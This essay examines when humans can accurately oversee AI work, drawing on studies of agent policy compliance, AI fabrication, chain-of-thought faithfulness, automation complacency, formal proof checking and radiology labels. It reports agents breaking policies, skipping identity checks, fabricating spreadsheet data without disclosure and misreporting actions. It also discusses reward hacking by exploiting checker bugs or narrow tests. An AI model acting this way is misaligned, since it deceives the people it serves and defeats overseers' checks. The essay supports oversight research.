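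The agent cancelled the right two flights, so the benchmark gave it full marks. But it had written to Sophia and issued a command in the same message, which its instructions forbade. It also told her that her itinerary "now makes more sense", despite a rule against subjective comments, and it never looked up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. Only the failure to confirm seems likely to hurt a customer, because a cancellation can fail without producing an error message.

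Deciding which deviations matter is therefore a large part of the check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect outcome in 58 of the conversations, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%). But in 449 of the 723 violations across all of Claude's conversations, the model had written to the customer and issued a command at the same time. An overseer who gets an alert for each one will soon stop reading alerts. Sharma and colleagues also ask whether an agent has done anything wrong if it skips a mandatory calculator and gets an easy sum right. The instructions did not distinguish strict requirements from advice.

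Other violations were clearly serious. Seven times, OpenAI's o4-mini made changes to an account without verifying the customer's identity. If the customer was genuine, inspecting the result would not reveal that the check had been skipped.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran a similar analysis on more recent models. They called a success corrupt if the agent had, for example, broken the policy, misstated it, made up data, or claimed to have done something it hadn't. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, compared with 76% to 78% of Mistral Large 3's. Mistral completed more of the retail tasks than Kimi K2 Thinking (68% against 61%) but fewer without a violation (16% against 27%).

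These results concern how well one AI can grade another against written rules. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three models being judged, and people confirmed 134 of 150 randomly selected findings. That rate is fairly good, but they checked only errors the judge had reported, so it does not measure how many the judge missed. Neither study tested whether a human overseer with the same rules and log would have reached the right verdict.

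### When the AI takes another route

A manual describes how people do a job, and an AI may do it differently. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared how people and AI agents did 16 tasks, such as checking attendance records, matching invoices and designing a logo. For each task they hired three qualified freelancers, who could use any software. They gave the same tasks to four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. This produced 48 recordings of people working and 64 of agents. The researchers used a language model to group the recorded clicks, keystrokes and commands into named steps, then matched the steps of different workers.

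People and agents appeared to work in much the same way. They shared 83% of their steps, almost always in the same order, although the match was about 75% in an appendix that included agents that got stuck and people who relied on AI. The match was highest in engineering (90%) and lowest in design (72%), so agents followed the human steps more closely when the work had a more fixed procedure.

The similarity mostly disappeared in the detailed steps. Agents wrote programs 93.8% of the time, even to make slides and logos, whereas people used a wide range of visual tools. The agents' detailed steps matched 34.9% of the steps of people who also wrote programs, but only 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't.

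Suppose a payroll manual tells the clerk to open each timesheet and enter the hours, and an AI instead writes a script that reads all 400 at once. The overseer could reject the script for departing from the manual, but would then lose most of the benefit of using an AI. To accept it, the overseer has to know what each step was for. A clerk who opens every timesheet will probably notice a blank one, even though the manual doesn't list this as a step. Wang and colleagues similarly observe that people working by hand can verify as they go, while people who produce outputs through programs need to check them separately.

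The agents were much faster than the humans, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower, and some of them hid their failures. One agent could not extract the data from scanned bills, so it entered plausible made-up numbers in a spreadsheet without mentioning this in its stated reasoning. Another had trouble reading the company reports a user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports instead. The study gives no overall rate of fabrication, and its models are now well out of date, so it is a poor guide to how often current agents fabricate data.

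The fabrication still suggests that procedure checks can miss invented data. When the researchers' software summarised what an agent had done, it often just restated the user's instruction. It described one step as writing a script to extract data from five receipts, when the agent had actually invented five entries. At the level of detail in most manuals, an agent that extracted the data and one that invented it would appear to have followed the same procedure.

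### What the log leaves out

Some logs are wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use a web-browsing agent to order a pizza. One participant, who also asked for garlic puffs and fries, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. An overseer should therefore prefer records from the shop's own system to the agent's account of what it did.

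It is harder to record why the AI did something than what it did. A payroll log may show that the AI opened an employee's contract and then paid her $22 an hour, but not whether it took the figure from the contract. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought could fill the gap in the record if it is what researchers call faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer.

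A model's written reasoning is often not faithful to how it reached its answer. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question, and models frequently use the hint without mentioning it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length before answering are generally more faithful, but not entirely so. According to the overview in *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. Some models also leave out key factors, which makes them hard to monitor even when what they write seems faithful.

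Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a model's reasoning affected its answer. They cut the reasoning off after each step and had the model finish 50 times from that point. They counted a step as important if it made the model much more likely to reach its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice remarked that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect on the answer, while the second raised the probability of the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

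AI judges that read only the text picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline, but much less well than the measurements would have allowed. Further training helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. The experiments used small models and maths problems, and human readers might do better or worse than the AI judges.

More encouragingly, the earlier research that Du and colleagues review found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A payroll AI that has to write out a long calculation will probably show how it got the total, but it may not need to write out its reasoning to decide whether a payment counts as wages. If so, written reasoning is more trustworthy for the steps an overseer could recompute anyway than for the judgements.

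### A bonus the manual does not settle

The employee who worked 45 hours at $20 an hour earned $950, including overtime. Suppose she also gets a $90 bonus that week. Under US federal law, a bonus that the employer promised in advance generally raises the hourly rate used to calculate overtime, while a truly discretionary one does not.

If the bonus was discretionary, she earns $950 + $90 = $1,040. If it was promised, her regular rate becomes ($900 + $90) / 45 = $22. Each of the five overtime hours adds half that rate, for a total of $55, so she earns $990 + $55 = $1,045.

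A manual can contain both calculations, and an AI can do either perfectly. But suppose that before a weekend stock count, her manager told the team, "I'll see you right for this." Somebody has to decide whether that was a promise. A written definition of "promise" would need interpreting too, like the guidance on who counts as an employee. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic and the order of the steps would approve both payslips, including the wrong one.

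Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* that this sort of gap is common, because companies give an AI only the procedure, but themselves also rely on exceptions, judgements and the memory of what went wrong before. They propose recording cases where a rule failed, working out which fact made the difference, and having the AI ask whenever it does not know that fact. The payroll manual might then include an instruction for the AI to ask whether anyone mentioned the bonus before the work was done.

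This would make oversight easier, since a reviewer can check whether the AI asked. But the meaning of the manager's remark would still be unclear, and the next difficult case may depend on a fact that nobody has thought to record. The proposal is also conceptual, so there is no evidence yet on how many errors it would prevent.

Condensing a policy into a checklist can also leave out conditions. Sharma and colleagues examined ten of the rules AgentPex had extracted and found that nine were fully accurate, while the tenth was missing the condition under which it applied.

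### Watching work that is nearly always right

AI should make the fewest mistakes on routine, codified work. This creates a problem for human oversight because people monitor reliable automation less closely, a tendency known as automation complacency.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. The system missed some faults, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. They caught far fewer when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The problem largely went away when watching the engine was their only task, so it seems to come from how people divide their attention.

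In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct, visibly failed the automatic checks, or contained a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. In an earlier set of interviews, one AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

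The coding study measured human oversight, and its results suggest that an overseer's confidence is weak evidence that the work is right. The study does not isolate the effect of complacency, because a silent defect is harder to find even for someone paying full attention.

Inattention can also be rational. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the better an AI gets, the more an organisation has to pay people to keep checking it, because they spend nearly all their effort on work that was already correct. The economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

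Suppose checking a payslip takes $2 worth of effort, and a careful check always finds and fixes any error. The employer can't see whether the reviewer checked, so it pays a reward for each payslip that turns out to be correct. If the AI gets 1% of payslips wrong, checking changes the result only one time in a hundred. The reward must be at least $2 / 0.01 = $200 per payslip to make checking worthwhile, and the employer has to pay it on almost every payslip.

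*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and reviewers are indifferent to risk, then as the AI's error rate falls, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort rises at least in inverse proportion. Under more elaborate schemes based only on accuracy, the minimum pay still rises, although it may do so more slowly.

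These models assume that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that the employer can pay them but not fine them. Many payroll clerks would check carefully out of professional pride, so $200 is surely too high. The direction of the effect is still plausible. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, although they also gave AI predictions too little weight overall.

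Checking a sample takes less work. In interviews summarised in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb rather than full review. But a sample can miss errors. If 1% of payslips are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no errors. A company that issues 10,000 payslips could therefore have about 100 wrong ones and find none of them in such an audit.

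| AI error rate | Reward per correct payslip to justify a $2 check | Chance that 100 random payslips contain no error | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $20 | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | $200 | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | 90% | 2,995 |

The figures in the last two columns are correct only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. A reviewer who overlooks half of them would need to check about 600 payslips, rather than 299, for a 95% chance of finding an error when the AI gets 1% wrong.

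### How much a written procedure helps

A written procedure can make sampling much more efficient because it identifies the unusual cases. Suppose that 5% of payslips include a bonus and that all of the AI's errors are among them. The overall error rate is still 1%, but one in five bonus payslips is wrong, so a random sample of 14 bonus payslips has about a 96% chance of including an error. The overseer can't tell from the manual which exceptions the AI gets wrong, but can use it as a sensible list of places to look.

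Clear rules also help with the incentive problem. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors with known answers among the ordinary work and paying reviewers for each one they catch. If 5% of payslips contain a planted error, a $40 reward per catch is enough to justify a $2 check, no matter how rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own. Someone can make a definitely wrong payslip in a few minutes, but it is much harder to write a research recommendation that looks plausible and that every expert would agree is wrong. The method works only if reviewers can't tell the planted errors from real ones.

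But following the rules is only weak evidence of a good result. Sharma and colleagues tested how well AgentPex's score for compliance with the response rules separates failed conversations from successful ones. When one failed and one successful conversation are picked at random, the failed one has the lower score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At one reasonable cut-off, the score flagged only 48% of the failures, partly because some failures, such as a wrong database entry, do not show up reliably in the conversation.

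Evidence from human reviewers is also discouraging. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 12 people three kinds of summary of an agent's finished work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary of what the task required. Those who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers built a new interface and tested it on another 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

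Those samples are small, and the participants had no official manual to compare the agent's steps with. A better test would give two groups of reviewers the same AI work and only one group the written procedure, but none of these studies did that. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on overseeing AI more generally for consisting mostly of artificial verification exercises and conceptual arguments.

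On this evidence, a written procedure probably improves oversight accuracy a lot when the steps themselves matter, as in verifying a customer's identity, and when software can compare the log with the rules. It helps much less when the overseer uses the steps to guess whether the result is good. For most payslips, recalculating the pay is a better check than reading how the AI arrived at it.

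## Checkable outputs: testing a result without knowing how it was produced

Recalculating a payslip takes about as much arithmetic as preparing it. Other results, like Euclid's proof, are much easier to check than to produce, so people can judge work they could not have done themselves. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025).

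### Why checking can be easier than doing

In a sudoku, the solver fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9. A puzzle with 30 printed digits leaves 51 empty cells, which can be filled in about 5 × 10^48 ways. Logic rules out most of these, but the solver still has to try possibilities and backtrack. To check the finished grid, someone confirms that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit and that the printed digits are unchanged. This takes a few minutes and no skill at sudoku, because the checker doesn't need to know how the solver chose the digits.

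A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with answers that somebody worked out beforehand. For a payroll program, the tests might check that 38 hours at $20 gives $760 and that 45 hours, including overtime, gives $950. Running them takes a second, but they cover only those inputs. A program that wrongly stopped paying overtime after the first ten extra hours would pass both tests. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) accordingly lists "code passes a specific test" as easy to verify, and whether code fulfils its specification as hard.

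A proof covers every case at once, but it is easy to check line by line only if no steps are missing. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, point out that the proofs mathematicians write are often incomplete and full of tacit assumptions, so a reader has to know the field to fill the gaps. A formal proof has no gaps, but writing one used to be laborious. According to Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, the engineers who proved the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and implementing the software. Language models now do much of that work. Langley adds that once the statement is correct, in theory it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains.

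Each of these checks relies on a codified description of what a solution looks like: the rules of sudoku, a list of expected answers, or the rules of logic. These descriptions don't explain how to find a solution. Wei notes that people can often create them in advance. For example, a marker can use the answer key for a maths competition to grade every final answer without being able to solve any of the problems.

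### Verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It breaks verifiability into five properties, which are not equally useful to a person judging a single piece of work:

| Property | Meaning | Value to a human overseer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what good solutions are | Essential, since otherwise no verdict is clearly right |
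| Fast to verify | Checking a solution takes seconds | Convenient, but an important decision can justify a week |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions can go through the check at once | Small, unless there is a lot of work to review |
| Low noise | The verdict closely tracks real quality | Essential |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions by quality | Small when accepting or refusing, larger when rewarding |

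The law is a claim about training, not human oversight. Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of graded attempts, so a check that takes an hour may be useless for training but good enough for a company deciding whether to sign a contract. A check can also be good for training and still leave the overseer unaware of what it omits. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. A layperson can see that a photo uploads, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

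Wei's evidence for the law is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This is weak support for a comparison between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks. Wei also notes that benchmarks lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there were few hard-to-verify benchmarks on which AI could have failed. But Wei also predicted that AI would solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, and this has held up well in mathematics.

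### A proof found without a manual

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …. Bernhard Riemann studied its extension to complex numbers. In 1859 he conjectured that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only at numbers whose real part is 1/2. Mathematicians use the positions of these zeros to estimate how often prime numbers occur.

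Nobody knew how to prove it. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that such problems are prized partly because solving them probably requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes his account of the search. Alpöge wanted to combine two quite different ideas that appear together in a simplified "toy" setting, and he guided the work to the analogous situation in the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

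*An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* (Zador, 2026) compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov by searching far more possibilities than a person could. The comparison is only a rough guide to what happened, because Zador is not a mathematician and relied on an automatic analysis. Even if the comparison is accurate, searching widely is too general a method for a newcomer to have followed to the proof.

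Alpöge released the proof not as a conventional paper but as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. Checking a major proof usually takes months, as Yates notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Williams reports that mathematicians were still working through a rival draft of about 900 pages, written without AI and shared by its author months before. That draft was unfinished, so the comparison is not quite fair, but even a polished 900-page argument would have taken specialists a long time to check.

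This is the strongest counterexample to the codifiability hypothesis. According to McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), no human had read all of the code, yet people could be more confident in it than in most published proofs, without having to trust the AI's values or Alpöge's care. Tao makes the general point in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence.

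### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement expresses what mathematicians mean. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* ≠ *c*^*n*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

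That mistake is fairly harmless, because Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement. Making the statement too easy is worse. If someone accidentally wrote a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covered only cubes, an AI could prove it, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

Formal code can also prove less than the claim it accompanies, even if the code contains no mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. In one paper, on a conjecture open since 1960, the code proved only one of the corollaries, but a reader who saw the Lean code attached could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the conjecture.

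The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), as part of their work on Mathlib, more than a year before the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version. After Alpöge's release, the community put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that the new theorem matched it exactly.

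Other theorems need far more reading. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which another AI system has proved, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. A statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. An overseer's accuracy on formal proofs therefore depends much more on the length of the statement, including its definitions, than on the length of the proof. *Turing Agent* (2026), which describes an AI system for verifying research mathematics, likewise treats faithfulness to the original claim as a separate requirement.

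### Whether the checker is sound

A small program called the kernel checks every Lean proof, and a bug in it could let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen any agent try this without explicit instructions, but it would be a particularly bad form of reward hacking because the overseer would see a false theorem marked as verified.

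One defence is to run several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Another is to prove that a checker works. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision, and that the official Lean kernel checks the proof. The proof assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent, and it does not rule out bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language.

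This resembles the argument that every codebook needs another codebook to explain it, but here people can reasonably stop checking once an error would go unnoticed only if several separately written programs all missed it in the same proof. The remaining risk of an error in the Riemann proof is far smaller than the ordinary risk that human referees miss a mistake.

Independent mathematicians could also repeat the whole process. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* includes this axiom check among its basic checks, because without it an author could assume the theorem as an axiom. Rubinstein then had a second, independently written kernel check the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on. Rubinstein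 ran the checks with Claude Code, which is a concern because the work being checked was Claude's, but published the scripts, and others reached the same result.

Such checks take little mathematical effort but sometimes need a lot of hardware. The Xena post is a first-hand account of looking at Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. The reviewer's own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic then lent one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An overseer who has to borrow equipment from the company under review is less independent than one who can run the check with their own.

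### Correct but not understood

Certification showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which most mathematicians already believed, but they also wanted to know why it is true. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying after the certification that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Part of the trouble was how Alpöge presented the work. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said a written version ran to over 250,000 pages, then called that figure a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages. On November 25 a group at Anthropic and Claude posted a Lean version of about 76,000 lines, and it passed all of Rubinstein's checks. Rubinstein had also used AI to draft a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, but its central inequality still rested on thirteen hypotheses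 that were not proved there.

De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI "proofs" have not done so. This is partly a dispute about what the word "proof" means. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) welcomes the proof but also holds that understanding is the goal, and looks forward to mathematicians coming to understand it together.

How useful Lean is to an overseer depends on what the AI was supposed to do. Lean can reliably check a proof of the hypothesis, but it cannot assess an explanation, written for number theorists, of why the hypothesis is true. Tao calls exposition a much "fuzzier" target than verification and warns that a text with too much AI polish may be easy to read but hard to learn from. A reader might then approve an explanation that taught them very little.

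### When checking costs as much as doing

Adding two 900-digit numbers is about as codified as a task can be, since children learn the procedure at school. But Wei points out that checking such a sum often takes as much work as doing it. Even without an asymmetry between doing and checking, an overseer can reach an accurate verdict by redoing the addition, but checking by hand saves no labour.

That becomes a problem when there is a lot of work. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of finding one number in a particular table in each of a million PDFs. To check an answer, someone has to open the file, find the table and read the number. At two minutes per file, checking them all would take one person about 17 working years. Translation is similar, because to be sure of a paragraph, a reviewer more or less has to translate it themselves.

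An essay full of facts can take longer to check than to write. Suppose an AI takes a minute to write an essay with 60 factual claims, and a person needs ten minutes to verify each claim. Checking them all takes ten hours. Skipping the check is risky because even if each claim has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, there is about a 45% chance (1 − 0.99^60) that at least one is wrong.

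The imbalance is even greater for many scientific hypotheses. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for the general population would take years. Researchers could write a very detailed protocol for the trial, and a reviewer could confirm that they followed it, but the trial would take just as long.

### Different reasons a result is hard to check

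People often call all such work "hard to verify", which hides large differences in what an overseer can do about it:

| Reason | Example | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expense | Reading a number from each of a million PDFs | More reviewers, or a sample |
| Delay | Recommending a diet | Waiting, or an early sign that predicts the result |
| Missing expertise | A client reading a legal memo | Another reviewer, or training |
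| Contested standards | Ranking research proposals | Agreement about what counts as good |
| Unobservable effects | Rejecting a proposal that nobody then funds | An experiment, such as funding some rejected proposals |

When an output is hard to check only because checking is expensive, more money usually solves the problem. Money can also buy expertise when the work is hard only for non-experts to check. A lawyer, for example, may immediately spot a missing precedent that the client would never notice. Money helps little when it takes a long time to learn whether an output was good. Developers may have replaced an AI model before anyone learns whether its advice was good, which is too late to correct that model.

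These obstacles affect AI graders differently. A second model may have legal expertise that the client lacks, so developers could train on its verdicts while the client remains unable to judge the memo. A model can also read a million PDFs cheaply. But *LLM's Verification Problem* objects that if checking is almost as hard as doing the task, it is unclear how much credibility a second model adds to the first. The second model might misread the same blurry table. No grader, human or AI, can observe today what a person's health will be in ten years.

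Codifiability best predicts how well humans can oversee a task when the main obstacle is disagreement about standards. If experts disagree about what makes a research proposal good, they will struggle both to write a manual for choosing one and to judge whether a particular choice was right. Codifiability is a poor predictor when the obstacle is that checking is expensive or slow, because thoroughly codified tasks can have the same problem.

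Matters of taste can be easy to check. *LLM's Verification Problem* sets artistic work aside because it has no objective standard, but Cunningham lists whether an image looks good and whether a joke is funny as easy to verify. If someone wants a picture for their own bedroom, their reaction largely settles whether it is good, even if they can't explain it. Judging a picture for a hospital waiting room is harder, because the overseer has to predict how other people will react.

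### How training weakens a test

A good test can become unreliable when developers train an AI to pass it. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are good, and an automatic test passes 98% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The test passes 588 good outputs and 120 bad ones, so about 17% of the outputs that pass are bad.

If training rewards every output that passes, it reinforces bad outputs that pass as strongly as good ones, while bad outputs that fail become rarer. The AI then produces more bad outputs that the test doesn't catch, such as payroll programs that work only for the listed examples, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. If the number of good outputs stays the same and the pass rate of bad ones rises to 80%, 320 bad outputs pass, which is 35% of all passes.

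| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good outputs that pass | 588 of 600 | 588 of 600 |
| Bad outputs that pass | 120 of 400 | 320 of 400 |
| Overall pass rate | 71% | 91% |
| Share of passes that are bad | 17% | 35% |
| Share of the test's verdicts that are right | 87% | 67% |

A manager who looked only at the overall pass rate would conclude that the AI had improved a lot, even though it had produced no more good outputs than before. Real training often improves the work as well, but in this example good outputs would have to rise from 600 to 800 just to bring the share of passes that are bad back to 17%.

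Something similar can happen without any training if an agent can run the test and try again. Suppose a task is too hard for the agent, so every attempt is bad, but each has an independent 30% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of five attempts passes is 83% (1 − 0.7^5). Attempts by the same model usually share faults, so the real figure would probably be lower, but an overseer should still ask how many attempts failed before one passed.

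Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people make it a target. According to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), Tao has warned that AI companies' financial incentives help make the use of AI in mathematics particularly vulnerable to it. Proof checkers resist this better than most tests. If a checker rejects every bad proof, training can't teach an AI to get one past it, so the AI could only exploit a badly written theorem statement or a bug. Ordinary software tests are much easier to exploit, because they can miss wrong answers on inputs they don't cover and faults that would lead a project's maintainers to reject the code.

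An overseer can detect the decline by using a more reliable method to examine a random sample of the outputs that passed. In the example, a sample of 50 would contain on average eight or nine bad outputs before training and about 18 afterwards. This works only as long as nobody also uses the more reliable method as a training reward.

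## Stable ground truth: when experts decide what counts as correct

Checking a sample with a more reliable method works only if one exists. For a payroll program, someone can recalculate the pay. For a lot of other work, the best anyone can do is ask an expert, and if two experts disagree, there may be no way to find out which is right.

### Facts, rules and verdicts

Ground truth can be a fact in the world, such as whether a lump contains cancer, which a biopsy will usually show. It can also follow from a formal rule, as overtime pay follows from the law and checkmate from the rules of chess. Where neither is available, people rely on the judgment of experts. If a panel decides that a research proposal is original, its decision may be the only standard for judging an AI's opinion of that proposal.

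The term "ground truth" blurs these differences. According to *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* (2026), the term has been used since the 1960s in remote sensing, where it can mean measurements taken on the ground rather than interpretations of remote data. In machine learning, it may mean only the information developers assume to be true. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) warn managers about this shift in meaning.

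Expert verdicts look much more codified once someone has stored them as labels. A spreadsheet of 10,000 mammograms might have a column that reads "malignant" or "benign", and the column would look the same whether the entries came from biopsies or from one tired radiologist. A program can compare an AI's answers with those labels in a second and report the accuracy to three decimal places. But if the labels are one radiologist's opinions, a score of 95% means only that the AI agreed with that radiologist 95% of the time.

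### Five tools in a radiology department

A large US hospital ran into this problem in 2019. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) is an 11-month study of how 23 managers there, most of them practising radiologists, decided whether to adopt five AI tools. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings and conducted 22 interviews.

The managers began with the accuracy figures the developers had published. Most were AUC values, which give the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the brain tumour tool, the developers used a similar scale to measure how well its outlines overlapped with an expert's.

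| Tool | Reported score | Source of the developers' labels | Standard in the hospital's own test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlining brain tumours | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | Outlines by one of four experts, revised and approved by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Estimating bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
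| Finding cancer on mammograms | 0.93 (radiologists: 0.11 lower) | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist |
| Classifying breast lesions on ultrasound | 0.88 (radiologists: about 0.05 lower) | Biopsies, or a physician's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist |
| Flagging urgent chest X-rays | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |

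The managers then asked who had produced the labels. One said she would trust the bone age tool more if its labels came from specialists who had read thousands of such X-rays rather than from briefly trained college students. The published claims satisfied the managers, but all five tools disappointed them when they tried them on the hospital's own cases. One manager called the brain tumour tool's segmentation "atrocious" and said it took "half the scalp with it."

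People can see that a scalp is not a tumour without an agreed standard. But when the managers put their own expert's outline on the screen, they found patchy areas in that too, and they would have drawn the edges in very different ways. Their field has several standards for outlining a tumour, which produce different outlines. The managers could reliably catch a gross error, but they had no reliable way to tell a good outline from a slightly better one.

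The manager testing the bone age tool made a similar discovery, admitting, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are." This is a problem for the codifiability hypothesis because estimating bone age is fairly codified. A radiologist compares the X-ray with a series of pictures in a medical atlas and picks the closest match. But hospitals use different atlases, radiologists disagree with one another, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. No further test can show who was right, so a newcomer could follow the written procedure and no one could say how accurate the result was.

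### What the labels left out

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Know-what is the part of expertise that fits in a label, such as "malignant". Know-how is everything a radiologist does to reach a diagnosis they are willing to act on, such as comparing the image with earlier ones, considering the patient's history, ordering another kind of scan, or phoning a colleague to argue about the case.

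The labels did not even reflect the experts' normal standard of work. The mammogram tool's developers wanted people and AI to have the same information, so they withheld patients' earlier images from the radiologists who read the mammograms for comparison. In ordinary practice, failing to look at earlier images counts as malpractice. The ultrasound tool's output was likewise based on two cropped images, without clinical facts that a radiologist would have considered.

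This explanation is plausible, but the study can't separate it from others. The tools may have done badly because the hospital's scanners or patients differed from the developers'. The hospital's tests may also have been unfair. The developers of the mammogram tool had used biopsies and reported that it beat radiologists, but the hospital graded it mostly against one radiologist's opinion. When that opinion was the standard and was wrong, the test counted a correct answer from the tool as an error. A manager said the results included many cases where the model was wrong and many where the radiologist was. The account of the tests is qualitative, so it doesn't show how far accuracy really fell, and tools from 2019 are a poor guide to current ones.

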